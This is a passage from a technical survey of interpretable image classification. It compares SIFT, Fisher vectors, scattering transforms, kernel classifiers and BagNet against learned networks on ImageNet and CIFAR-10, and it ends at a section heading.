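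A solver also needs a precise statement to prove. It can prove that a network's label stays the same if certain bits change, but not that the label is correct for every photograph of a cat, because nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a cat.

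## What did hand-built features achieve before deep learning?

A Tsetlin machine or a gate network has to learn which combinations of pixels matter. Until 2012, most computer vision researchers did much of that work by hand and gave the resulting features to a simple classifier, usually a linear one. Their results show how much accuracy hand-built features add, and the network that beat them in 2012 shows how much more learned features add.

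### Describing patches by their edges

The first step describes thousands of small, overlapping patches of the image. The most common descriptor was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which starts from differences in brightness L between the neighbours of each pixel:

d_x = L(x+1, y) − L(x−1, y) and d_y = L(x, y+1) − L(x, y−1)

strength = √(d_x² + d_y²) and direction = arctan(d_y / d_x)

If d_x is 30 and d_y is 40, brightness changes with a strength of 50 in a direction of 53 degrees. SIFT divides a patch of 16 by 16 pixels into 16 cells of 4 by 4 pixels. In each cell it adds up the strengths in each of eight directions, 45 degrees apart, which gives 128 numbers per patch. If a pixel's direction falls between two of the eight, SIFT splits its strength between them, so in the example about 41 of the 50 goes to the 45-degree total and 9 to the 90-degree total, before SIFT gives more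 weight to pixels near the centre of the patch.

Each of these choices removes a variation that people knew was irrelevant. Brightening the whole patch by a constant leaves the differences unchanged. Raising the contrast multiplies all 128 numbers by the same factor, which disappears when SIFT rescales the list to a fixed length. An edge that moves by a pixel or two often stays in the same cell.

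Other descriptors worked in similar ways. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) also count edge directions in a grid of cells, but usually over a whole object. Local binary patterns (LBP) describe texture by recording which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is.

### Counting visual words

The second step summarises all the patches in one list of fixed length. A clustering program sorts descriptors from many training images into groups and keeps the average of each group as a "visual word". Every patch in a new image then counts as an instance of the nearest word. The resulting list of counts is a bag of visual words, so named because it ignores where the patches were. (Some later methods learn their dictionaries from patches of pixels and skip the descriptors.)

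Suppose that a descriptor has just two numbers, the strength of vertical edges and that of horizontal edges. The vocabulary has three words: "vertical" at (1, 0), "horizontal" at (0, 1) and "blank" at (0, 0). A picture of a vertical bar has four patches:

| Patch | Descriptor | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | vertical |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | vertical |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.0) | blank |
| 4 | (0.0, 0.1) | blank |

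For patch 2, the squared distances to the three words are 0.08, 1.28 and 0.68, so "vertical" is nearest. Half of the patches are vertical, none are horizontal and half are blank, so the vector (0.5, 0, 0.5) represents the image. A linear classifier with weights (1, −1, 0) gives this vector a score of 0.5, and a positive score means "vertical bar".

If the bar moves to the other side of the picture, the counts stay the same and so does the label. No linear classifier on raw pixels can do this for bars in every position. But the counts also discard useful information. A T and an upside-down T contain the same strokes, so a classifier using this vocabulary cannot tell them apart.

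A spatial pyramid restores some of the layout by counting words separately in different regions. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, used the whole image plus its top, middle and bottom thirds. This helps tell a T from an upside-down T, because the T's bar falls in the top third rather than the bottom third.

### Fisher vectors

A count records only which word was nearest. A Fisher vector also records how the patches differ from that word. It treats each word k as a bell-shaped cloud of descriptors with centre μ_k, spread σ_k and frequency w_k, and computes

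g_k = 1/(T√w_k) · Σ_t γ_t(k) (x_t − μ_k)/σ_k

Here T is the number of patches, x_t is the descriptor of patch t, and γ_t(k) is the probability that patch t belongs to word k. In the example, the two vertical patches differ from their word by (−0.1, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.2), an average of (−0.15, 0.15). A bag of words records only two vertical edges, while the Fisher vector also records that they are a little weak and slightly tilted. A second set of numbers is based on comparing the squared differences with the word's usual spread.

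Sánchez and colleagues showed that word counts are the special case of Fisher vectors in which only the frequencies w_k matter. With 256 words and 128 numbers per descriptor, a bag of words has 256 entries, while the two sets of differences in a Fisher vector have 2 × 128 × 256 = 65,536. Lecture slides from Qualcomm reproduce a comparison of five encodings on photographs of twenty kinds of object. Fisher vectors scored highest, with a mean average precision of 61.7 percent, and the lowest score was 55.3 percent.

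The last step is a linear classifier for each class, typically a support vector machine, whose weights separate that class from all the others by the widest possible margin.

### The ImageNet challenge from 2010 to 2012

The yearly ImageNet competition tested this approach on a thousand classes. Russakovsky and colleagues list these top-5 errors for the best two teams in each year:

| Year | Winner | Error | Runner-up | Error |
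|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | Xerox (XRCE) | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | 25.8% | University of Amsterdam | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | University of Tokyo (ISI) | 26.2% |

A basic bag of visual words did badly. The organisers of the 2010 ImageNet challenge supplied counts for 1,000 visual words, and a linear model that SRI International built on them had an error of 75.4 percent, according to ImageNet's results page. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010* (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010) reports an error of 80 percent for the organisers' own baseline. Guessing would give 99.5 percent. Better encodings and more descriptors therefore accounted for most of what the winners achieved.

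Combining systems also helped. The 2010 winners used SIFT and LBP descriptors with two different encodings. Their entry with only one encoding had an error of 34.6 percent, slightly higher than that of Xerox's Fisher vectors. In 2012, the Tokyo team trained separate classifiers on Fisher vectors from four kinds of descriptor and added up their weighted scores.

This approach worked much better on some classes than others. Averaged over all entries from 2010, the top-5 error was 12 percent for odometers and 21 percent for monarch butterflies, which have a distinctive pattern in almost every photograph. It was 87 percent for paintbrushes and needles.

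AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, used no hand-built features. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper, describe it as a convolutional network with 60 million weights. Its input was the pixels' red, green and blue values, minus their average over the training set. It had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards. After training, many first-layer filters detected edges in particular directions, much as SIFT does by design, and others responded to blobs of colour.

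The Toronto team beat the Tokyo team by 9.8 points using only the competition's training images. With extra ImageNet images, the Toronto team's error fell to 15.3 percent and the margin grew to 10.9 points. ImageNet's analysis found that AlexNet, the Toronto entry, did better in nearly all categories, so the margin did not come from a few easy classes. Progress with hand-built features had also stalled. The best such entry in 2012 had about the same error as the 2011 winner, though the test images were different.

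### How much did learning the features add?

The winning error rate of 16.4 percent came from averaging the predictions of five networks. A single network, which also averaged its predictions over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, had an error rate of 18.2 percent. The 2010 test images allow a more careful comparison because the organisers released their labels.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, made this comparison in 2013 while trying to bring the old pipeline up to date. They argued that it was too shallow, because it goes straight from small patches to a summary of the whole image and misses structures of intermediate size. They therefore added one layer:

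1. Compute a Fisher vector for each of many small, overlapping regions.
2. Reduce each vector to 1,000 numbers, the scores of linear classifiers for the 1,000 classes.
3. Join the numbers of neighbouring regions in blocks of two by two, then compress them.
4. Treat the results as new descriptors and compute a second Fisher vector from them for the whole image.

The final linear classifier receives Fisher vectors from both layers.

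| System, tested on the 2010 images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | 52.9% | 71.8% |
| Fisher vectors (Simonyan and colleagues) | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| Fisher vectors with an extra layer (Simonyan and colleagues) | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| AlexNet, one view of each image (Krizhevsky and colleagues) | 61.0% | 81.7% |
| AlexNet, ten views (Krizhevsky and colleagues) | 62.5% | 83.0% |

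With one view of each image, AlexNet's lead over ordinary Fisher vectors was 5.3 points in top-5 accuracy, about half its margin in the competition. The extra layer reduced the lead to 2.5 points. This comparison still slightly favours AlexNet, because it trained on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images and the Fisher systems used only the originals.

Simonyan and colleagues also multiplied their system's class probabilities by those of their own copy of AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy rose from 83.2 to 85.6 percent, so the two made partly different mistakes. Averaging several convolutional networks also raises accuracy, so the gain does not prove that hand-built features captured something the network could not learn.

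These figures make the old pipeline a useful baseline for transparent models. A linear classifier on raw ImageNet pixels would probably get a few percent top-1, so human-designed features, with a vocabulary fitted to the training images, added roughly 50 points. AlexNet added another 7. The 2026 transformer of Wang and colleagues, also trained only on the competition's images, reached 86.0 percent on the 2012 validation set, more than 23 points above AlexNet, though the two were tested on different images. Most of the advantage of learned features over hand-built ones therefore came after 2012. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the winning entries' top-5 error fell from 16.4 percent in 2012 to 6.7 in 2014 and 2.25 in 2017, when the competition's classification track ended. A trained human's top-5 error is about 5 percent.

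Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the change to scale, arguing that with enough data and computation, learning beats programming on tasks that combine many noisy cues. Their results on a larger version of ImageNet, with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images, fit this view. A version of AlexNet with one more layer had a top-5 error of 40.9 percent, against 60.9 percent for the best earlier system, a margin twice as large as in the competition.

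Researchers kept working on the old pipeline. *Encoding High Dimensional Local Features by Sparse Coding Based Fisher Vectors*, for example, proposes a richer model of the patches, because a few hundred visual words are not enough for descriptors with many more numbers than SIFT. Fisher vectors remained competitive enough to appear in every ImageNet challenge up to 2014.

### Smaller images

On MNIST, simpler human-designed steps such as deskewing were nearly sufficient. The list *databases for AI* gives an error of 0.56 percent for a 2002 support vector machine that worked on deskewed digits. The classifier was nonlinear, since it could weigh products of up to nine pixels, and its training data included shifted copies of the digits. Its error is within half a percentage point of that of the best convolutional networks, so elaborate descriptors had little room to improve on it.

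CIFAR-10 is a better test. Logistic regression on its pixels reached 37.3 percent accuracy, while the better of two Tsetlin machines given gradient histograms reached 68.5 percent. The classifiers differ, so the features account for only part of that 31-point gap. In the same experiments, a Tsetlin machine given colour values instead of histograms reached 75.4 percent. The histograms record edge directions but not colour, which helps to distinguish frogs from ships, and a classifier that can combine neighbouring pixels can find some edges itself. Krizhevsky and colleagues mention a four-layer convolutional network that had already reached 89 percent.

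### Which stages were transparent?

People specified every step in computing the descriptors, and each of SIFT's 128 numbers has a plain meaning, such as "strength of 45-degree edges in the top left cell". Visual words are harder to interpret. A clustering program chose them, and the patches nearest to each word may not show any recognisable part of an object when a reader looks at them.

Fisher vectors are even harder to interpret. Before computing them, Simonyan and colleagues followed the usual practice of replacing the descriptor's numbers with uncorrelated weighted mixtures of those numbers. An entry in the vector then measures how far a mixture of many edge directions in many cells differs from its average for one visual word. Few people could explain why a large value should count as evidence for a weasel, even though the entry has an exact definition that anyone can state.

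With 65,536 vector entries and 1,000 classes, the linear classifier has 66 million weights, slightly more than AlexNet. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need ten years to apply them to one image. Shorter vectors are less accurate. In the tests by Sánchez and colleagues, Fisher vectors with only 16 visual words and about 4,000 entries reached 64.2 percent top-5 accuracy on the 2010 images, 12 points below the larger vectors of Simonyan and colleagues. In the official ImageNet (2012) results, Xerox and its partner INRIA had an error of 33.4 percent with 64,000 entries per image and 27.1 percent with about a million, which requires a billion weights.

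Combining systems made the strongest entries harder to follow. In 2012, the Oxford team trained one set of classifiers on Fisher vectors and another on cropped objects, ran separate object detectors, and then trained a further classifier on the scores of all three. Each part had a published definition, but explaining why an image got its label would have required tracing the image through every part.

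In a single system that uses unnormalised Fisher vectors, a linear classifier's score splits exactly into one contribution per patch, because each vector is an average over patches. A map of these contributions would show which parts of the image supported the label. BagNet, a later neural network, similarly adds up evidence from patches but learns how to score them. The most accurate Fisher systems lost the exact split because they took the square root of each entry's size after averaging, so the entries were no longer sums of separate patch contributions.

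## How far do fixed filters and kernels go without learned features?

People designed SIFT by judging which variations in a patch of pixels don't matter. A scattering transform computes similar measurements, but its form follows from mathematical limits on how much the output can change when a picture shifts or stretches. Its coefficients still count as hand-built features because people chose the filters. Kernel classifiers instead compare a new picture with the training images. In the basic versions of scattering and kernel classifiers, training fits only the final weights, so their scores show how accurate a classifier can be without learned features.

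### The scattering transform

A wavelet is a small ripple that fades out in every direction and whose values average to zero. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) uses pairs of wavelets with the same size and direction but a quarter of a cycle apart. The scattering transform slides both over the picture, as a convolutional network does with its filters. From their responses a and b, it keeps only the modulus, √(a² + b²).

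A single row of pixels shows why. Suppose the row has stripes two pixels wide (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on), and the paired filters are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1):

| Pixels under the filters | a | b | Modulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.41 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

The responses a and b each average to zero along the row, so averaging them would hide the stripes. The modulus is 1.41 wherever the stripes begin, and 0 for a plain grey row. A smoothing filter φ then averages the modulus over a window 2^J pixels wide, which gives the first-order coefficients:

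S₁(λ₁) = |x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ φ

Here x is the image, ⋆ means sliding a filter over it, and ψ_λ₁ is the wavelet with scale and direction λ₁. With suitable wavelets, these numbers nearly equal SIFT's totals of edge strength in each direction.

The average does not show where in the window the strong responses were. Faint stripes across the whole window give the same result as stripes twice as strong across half of it. The transform therefore applies the wavelets again, this time to the map of moduli:

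S₂(λ₁, λ₂) = ||x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| ⋆ φ

This map is flat for the faint stripes, so S₂ is close to zero, but not for the patchy ones. A third round adds little, since third-order coefficients with 16-pixel windows carried only 0.16 percent of the energy (the sum of squared values) in a standard set of object photographs.

The scattering network in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) computes 1 + JL + J(J−1)L²/2 coefficients per colour at each position, for J scales and L directions. With three scales and eight directions, a CIFAR image has 651 coefficients across its three colours at each of 16 positions, or 10,416 in all, compared with 3,072 pixel values.

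### Why small shifts and stretches change little

Suppose each point u of a picture moves by a small displacement τ(u). Bruna and Mallat give this limit on how far the coefficients can move, leaving out a term that is negligible for smooth displacements:

change in S ≤ C · m · ‖x‖ · (max|τ| / 2^J + max|∇τ|)

C is a constant, m is the number of layers, ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values, and ∇τ measures how differently neighbouring points move. If the whole picture moves two pixels and the windows are 16 pixels wide, the bracket is 2/16, or 0.125, and wider windows lower it further. A smooth stretch of 2 percent makes the second term 0.02. A linear classifier's templates lack this protection against small shifts and stretches.

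Wavelets tolerate small stretches better than the alternative of measuring the strength of each frequency over the whole picture and ignoring position. Shifting the picture doesn't change those whole-picture measurements, but stretching it does. If a picture has 100 fine stripes across its width, stretching it by 2 percent leaves about 98, which counts towards a different frequency. A wavelet responds to a band of neighbouring frequencies, so its response barely changes.

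Ignoring deformation completely would be harmful, because a large enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7. The coefficients therefore change in proportion to the deformation, and a classifier can learn how much change to tolerate.

### Accuracy when training fits only the classifier

Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, fitted linear classifiers to pixels and to second-order scattering coefficients:

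| Dataset | Linear, on pixels | Linear, on scattering | Black-box reference | Gap for scattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.6% | 99.2% | 99.91% | 0.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 72.3% | 97% | 25 points |
| ImageNet, top-1 | – | 27.0% | 86.0% | 59 points |

Scattering is almost as accurate as learned features on digits, where most of the variation within a class comes from shifts and deformations. It also works well with few training examples. Bruna and Mallat combined it with a simple classifier that describes each digit class by its average and main directions of variation. Trained on 1,000 images, this classifier had an error of 2.3 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for a convolutional network that had to learn its filters from the same images.

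More elaborate versions do better on small photographs. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) also tracked how responses vary with direction, and reached 82.3 percent on CIFAR-10 after selecting the most useful coefficients. *Dual-Tree Wavelet Scattering Network with Parametric Log Transformation for Object Classification* (2017) reports 82.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56.7 percent on CIFAR-100 with a support vector machine. The CIFAR-100 score is 19 points below the small convolutional network's score when trained from scratch. The exact shape of the wavelets is not critical. *Deep Haar Scattering Networks* (2015) used only sums and absolute differences of pairs of numbers and still reached 78.7 percent on CIFAR-10.

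On ImageNet, scattering with a linear classifier is only about half as accurate as Fisher vectors, which reached 54.3 percent top-1 on the same images. Oyallon and colleagues could reconstruct recognisable pictures from the scattering coefficients, so lost information is probably not the main reason. Fisher vectors use a visual vocabulary fitted to the training images and describe about 20,000 overlapping patches per picture, compared with 196 positions for scattering. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) add in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* that scattering handles shifts and deformations but not clutter or the different forms objects of one class can take.

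*Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2014) fitted linear classifiers to two fixed scattering layers and to the first two layers of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the scattering layers scored 68.8 percent and the two learned layers 66.2 percent. All seven learned layers scored 85.5 percent. Fixed filters can therefore replace the network's early layers, but most of its advantage comes from the later ones.

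### What each learned part adds on ImageNet

Several groups kept the wavelets fixed and trained more of the processing that follows them. The smallest change replaces the linear classifier with an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 4,096 units. In the 2019 experiments by Zarka and colleagues, this raised top-1 accuracy from 26.1 to 42.0 percent.

In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) added a learned encoder. Its three layers process the 1,251 scattering coefficients at each position separately, using the same weights everywhere, and only the final layers of the network combine information from different positions. The top-1 error was 43.0 percent, compared with 43.1 for AlexNet. Each encoded position describes an area of about 16 by 16 pixels, so reaching AlexNet's accuracy does not require wide receptive fields before the final layers.

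The 2019 network of Zarka and colleagues replaces the encoder with a single learned dictionary of 2,048 patterns, the columns of a matrix D. At each position it approximates the scattering coefficients β by a combination of a few patterns, with non-negative amounts α chosen to minimise

½‖Dα − β‖² + λ Σ α_m

The second term penalizes the amount of each pattern used. If the patterns were perpendicular, the amount of each would be its match with β, minus λ, or zero if that were negative. With λ = 0.4, for example, matches of 0.9 and 0.3 would give amounts of 0.5 and 0. In the trained network only about 4 percent of the amounts are above zero, so about 80 patterns describe each position and the network discards the rest of the signal as clutter. Adding the dictionary raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 26.1 to 51.6 percent and that of the network with two hidden layers from 42.0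 to 59.2 percent. Training also fitted a step that compresses the coefficients before the dictionary is applied, but removing that step or replacing it with a standard compression lowered accuracy by less than two points.

Zarka and colleagues (2020) added a learned step after every scale to mix the channels, which are the maps made by different wavelets. Only the fixed wavelets compared neighbouring positions. With learned mixing, a linear classifier's top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 73.0 to 42.3 percent. Adding a second learned mixing step at each scale, with a threshold that sets weak responses to zero, lowered it to 29.7 percent. The same two changes cut the CIFAR-10 error from 27.7 to 12.8 and then to 7.6 percent.

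| What training fits after the fixed wavelets | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier (Zarka and colleagues, 2020) | 27.0% |
| Classifier with two hidden layers (Zarka and colleagues, 2019) | 42.0% |
| One dictionary, linear classifier (Zarka and colleagues, 2019) | 51.6% |
| Encoder at each position, then fully connected layers (Oyallon and colleagues, 2017) | 57.0% |
| Channel mixing at every scale, linear classifier (Zarka and colleagues, 2020) | 57.7% |
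| One dictionary, two hidden layers (Zarka and colleagues, 2019) | 59.2% |
| Channel mixing and thresholds at every scale, linear classifier (Zarka and colleagues, 2020) | 70.3% |
| *For comparison:* ResNet-18, all filters learned | 69.8% |

Oyallon and colleagues also put a shortened ResNet on top of scattering in 2017. The combined model's top-5 error was 11.4 percent, close to ResNet-18's 10.9 percent.

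These results show that a network can match ResNet-18 with fixed spatial filters, provided it learns how to combine their outputs. Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2022), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, found that a network with the modulus as its non-linear step can match ResNets of similar depth, and that replacing the modulus with thresholding makes accuracy much worse. But ResNet-18 is 16 points less accurate than the best transformer trained on the same images, and the learned matrices that combine the filter outputs are no easier to read than the weights of other networks.

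### Comparing a picture with the training images

A kernel classifier doesn't need a list of features. It scores class k by adding up the new picture's similarity to every training image:

s_k(x) = Σ_i a_ik K(x, x_i)

K is a fixed measure of similarity, x_i is training image i, and training determines the weights a_ik. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a simpler relative that uses only the most similar image. The most common measure for raw pixels is the Gaussian kernel

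K(x, x_i) = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as they differ. The setting σ determines how fast it falls.

This approach can label all four two-by-two pictures of bars correctly, which no linear classifier on the pixels can do, but it mislabels a bar that is missing from the training set. The left bar (1, 0, 1, 0) differs from the right bar in all four pixels but from the top and bottom bars in only two. With σ = 1, its similarity is 1 to itself, 0.14 to the right bar and 0.37 to each horizontal bar. If all four pictures are in the training set, with weights of +1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones, the left bar scores 1 + 0.14 − 0.37 − 0.37 = 0.40 and gets the correct label. If the left bar is left out, it scores −0.60 and is labelled horizontal. A nearest-neighbour classifier makes the same mistake.

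Comparing pixels works when the training set contains a similar object in nearly the same position. On MNIST, Bruna and Mallat got 98.6 percent accuracy from a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, six points more than a linear classifier. The same kernel on scattering coefficients reached 99.57 percent. On CIFAR-10, Stanford's course notes on image classification report only about 39 percent for a nearest-neighbour classifier on pixels, because two photographs with similar backgrounds can be closer in pixel values than two photographs of horses.

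### Comparing patches

Comparing small patches instead of whole pictures removes much of this dependence on position. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, built a dictionary directly from pixels:

1. Cut random 6-by-6 patches from the training images and whiten them, which removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels.
2. Sort the patches into 4,000 groups and keep the average of each group.
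3. Compare every patch of a new image with these averages, keeping only the better-than-average matches.
4. Add up the matches in each quarter of the image and give the totals to a linear classifier.

This method is close to a bag of visual words without SIFT. It uses the labels only in the last step, and it reached 79.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods*, Thiry, Arbel and colleagues (2021) used whitened patches from the training images and came close to the accuracy of much more complicated kernels.

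A simple convolutional kernel compares every patch of one image with every patch of another:

K(x, x′) = Σ_p Σ_q k(patch p of x, patch q of x′)

An ear at the top left of one picture then adds to its similarity with a picture that has a similar ear at the bottom right. Deeper versions repeat the comparison on larger and larger areas, as the layers of a convolutional network do.

Tangent kernels come from neural networks themselves. If f(x) is a network's output, its gradient ∇f(x) lists how much a small change in each weight would change that output. The kernel is

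K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

so two images are similar if the same small changes in the weights raise the output for both. In a network with infinitely wide layers, this kernel stays the same throughout training, and training gives the same result as fitting a kernel classifier. Such a network has features, but it never adapts them to the data.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, computed the neural tangent kernel exactly for convolutional networks and got about 77 percent on CIFAR-10, about six points below an ordinary network of the same design. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, reached 89 percent with a related kernel, eight points below the best convolutional networks of 2017. They added mirrored images, pooling over nearby positions and the patch method of Coates and colleagues,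 so their most accurate kernel depends partly on patches from the training set.

Exact kernels are impractical on ImageNet because fitting the weights usually requires the similarity between every pair of training images. That is 2.5 billion numbers for CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 trillion for ImageNet. A patch dictionary doesn't need these similarities, and Thiry and colleagues ran theirs on ImageNet.

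A kernel classifier's score is exactly the sum of one contribution per training image, so a reader could list the images that counted most towards "frog". But the full sum might have 50,000 terms, most of them tiny. Adding them up at five seconds each would take almost three days, and the reader would still not know why a deep kernel treats two images as similar.

### What a mathematical specification tells a reader

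An exact specification lets us prove properties of a classifier. With suitably scaled wavelets, two pictures' scattering coefficients are never further apart than their pixel values. Suppose a linear classifier on these coefficients puts "cat" 2 points ahead of "dog", and the difference between the two classes' weights has Euclidean length 4. A change to the picture of length less than 2/4 = 0.5 cannot put "dog" ahead. If brightness is measured from 0 to 1, changing 100 pixels by less than 0.05 each stays below this limit.

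In *Bayesian Scattering*, Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues (2026) value the fixed filters for another reason: they cannot overfit the training images. The researchers propose scattering with a simple kernel model as an interpretable baseline for estimating uncertainty, and don't aim for the highest accuracy.

A reader learns much less from the specification about why a picture gets its label. A second-order coefficient might measure how unevenly fine vertical detail is spread, at a coarser diagonal scale, in one part of the blue channel. As with the entries of a Fisher vector, a reader can't tell from the definition why a high value should count against "truck". A linear classifier using all 10,416 coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image would have 104,160 weights, and a person would need six days to apply them.

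Learning more parts weakens the specification further. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A network has generic algorithmic interpretability if its architecture follows a known algorithm whatever its weights are. A dictionary network qualifies because it computes a sparse code with any dictionary, and Zhang and colleagues put transformers built on rate reduction in the same category. Specific algorithmic interpretability also requires the trained weights to have a known role.

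Training can make a network depart from the formula meant to describe it. When Zarka and colleagues let their 2019 network use a second learned matrix to compute the code, top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.2 to 62.8 percent, but the output no longer came close to minimising that formula.

To keep the specific kind, Zhang and colleagues started with a network that computes an exact scattering transform, then trained all its weights with a penalty λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖² for moving away from their starting values Θ₀. They tested it on photographs of textures (DTD and SuroTex), satellite images (EuroSAT) and photographs of materials (MINC-2500). With all the training data, the accuracies were:

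| Network | DTD | EuroSAT | MINC-2500 | SuroTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scattering, linear classifier | 35.4% | 87.1% | 40.6% | 94.6% |
| Fine-tuned, strong penalty (λ = 1) | 40.8% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 43.3% | 94.5% | 57.2% | 98.9% |
| Same network from random weights | 34.1% | 92.0% | 55.4% | 98.8% |
| Fixed wavelets, learned channel mixing | 21.9% | 92.0% | 69.6% | 99.5% |

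Networks kept close to the algorithm scored one to seven points lower than networks fine-tuned without a penalty. The gap was largest on MINC-2500, whose photographs look least like uniform textures. On that dataset, learned channel mixing beat exact scattering by 29 points. With little training data, the algorithm was a better starting point than random weights. On half a percent of the EuroSAT training images, the network fine-tuned from the algorithm without a penalty reached 64.8 percent, compared with 45.4 percent from random weights and 43.9 percent with learned channel mixing.

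Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets, which must average to zero. The filters of the randomly initialised network clearly failed this test. Most fine-tuned filters came close to passing, although the worst ones drifted further from a zero average as the training set grew. The strong penalty kept the fine-tuned filters' directions and scales almost unchanged. These tests examine each filter separately, but fine-tuning also lets the network combine channels that scattering keeps apart. A network made of recognisable wavelets may therefore still combine them in ways nobody can explain.

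*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) trains only the width, direction, frequency and aspect ratio of each wavelet, so every filter remains a wavelet and a reader can see what training changed. On CIFAR-10, training made the filters respond to a narrower range of directions, probably because edges help to identify objects, while on textures it made the range wider. With few training images, the learned settings gave clearly higher accuracy than the standard ones.

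## How much of ImageNet can be classified by adding up small patches?

BagNet reverses the design of scattering networks, which fix the early filters and train the later steps. It learns how to process each small patch of the image, then combines the results with a plain average. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet as a deep network whose decisions are easier to explain. Its accuracy also shows how well a classifier can do on ImageNet without relating one patch to another.

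### Scoring each patch separately

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the channels at a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. The few remaining 3-by-3 filters determine the patch size. Because the network repeatedly halves the resolution, later ones widen the field more, and it grows from 3 pixels across to 5, 9, 17 and 33. The three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, are named after the width of their patches.

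The network turns each patch p into a list of 2,048 features, f(p). A linear classifier with weights w_c then scores the patch for class c, and the picture's score is the average over all N patches:

s_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(p)

The patches overlap. If they start eight pixels apart, a 224-pixel picture has 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 33 pixels.

Suppose a picture has only four patches with two features each, and the weights for "bicycle" are (3, −1):

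| Patch | Features | Score for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 12 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 5 |

The four scores average 5. Averaging the features first gives (2, 1), and 3 × 2 − 1 is also 5. The order makes no difference because both steps are linear. *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues, 2023) used this to get every patch score from one run of the network, whereas the original BagNet had to process the patches individually to map their scores.

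An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends with an average and a linear classifier, so its score can be split into local scores in the same way. But its receptive field is more than 400 pixels across, wider than the picture, so each local score can depend on the whole image. The split is informative in BagNet only because each local score depends on so few pixels.

### Accuracy and speed

Brendel and Bethge reached 80.5 percent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 17-pixel patches, about the level of AlexNet, and 87.6 percent with 33-pixel patches. Bags of visual words and their refinements had scored below 80.5 percent. *PatchGuard* (2020), a study of defences against stickers that fool classifiers, also reports top-1 scores, including some on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The ImageNet scores for ResNet-50 come from *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*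 (2018).

| Network | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet top-5 | ImageNette top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | – | – | 92.5% |
| BagNet-17 | 56.5% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| BagNet-33 | about 67% | 87.6% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 93.0% | 99.6% |

A classifier that adds up evidence from 33-pixel patches scores about 9 points below ResNet-50 in top-1 accuracy and 5 points below in top-5. Each patch covers 2 percent of the picture, so most of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet can be reached without knowing how the parts fit together.

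*PatchGuard* reports 85.4 percent accuracy for BagNet-17 and 97.0 percent for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 192 pixels. At that scale, a 17-pixel patch is about three original pixels wide, or a few more because enlargement usually blends neighbouring pixels. The best single Tsetlin machine, which matches logical clauses against 5-by-5 patches, reached 75.4 percent. Both models rely on tiny patches, so much of the ten-point difference between them probably comes from the deep network BagNet uses to score its patches, though pretraining on ImageNet may also have helped.

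BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, the network it was adapted from. Brendel and Bethge measured 155 images per second for BagNet and 570 for ResNet-50. BagNet downsamples the image less, so it has to process many more positions.

### What the patches give away

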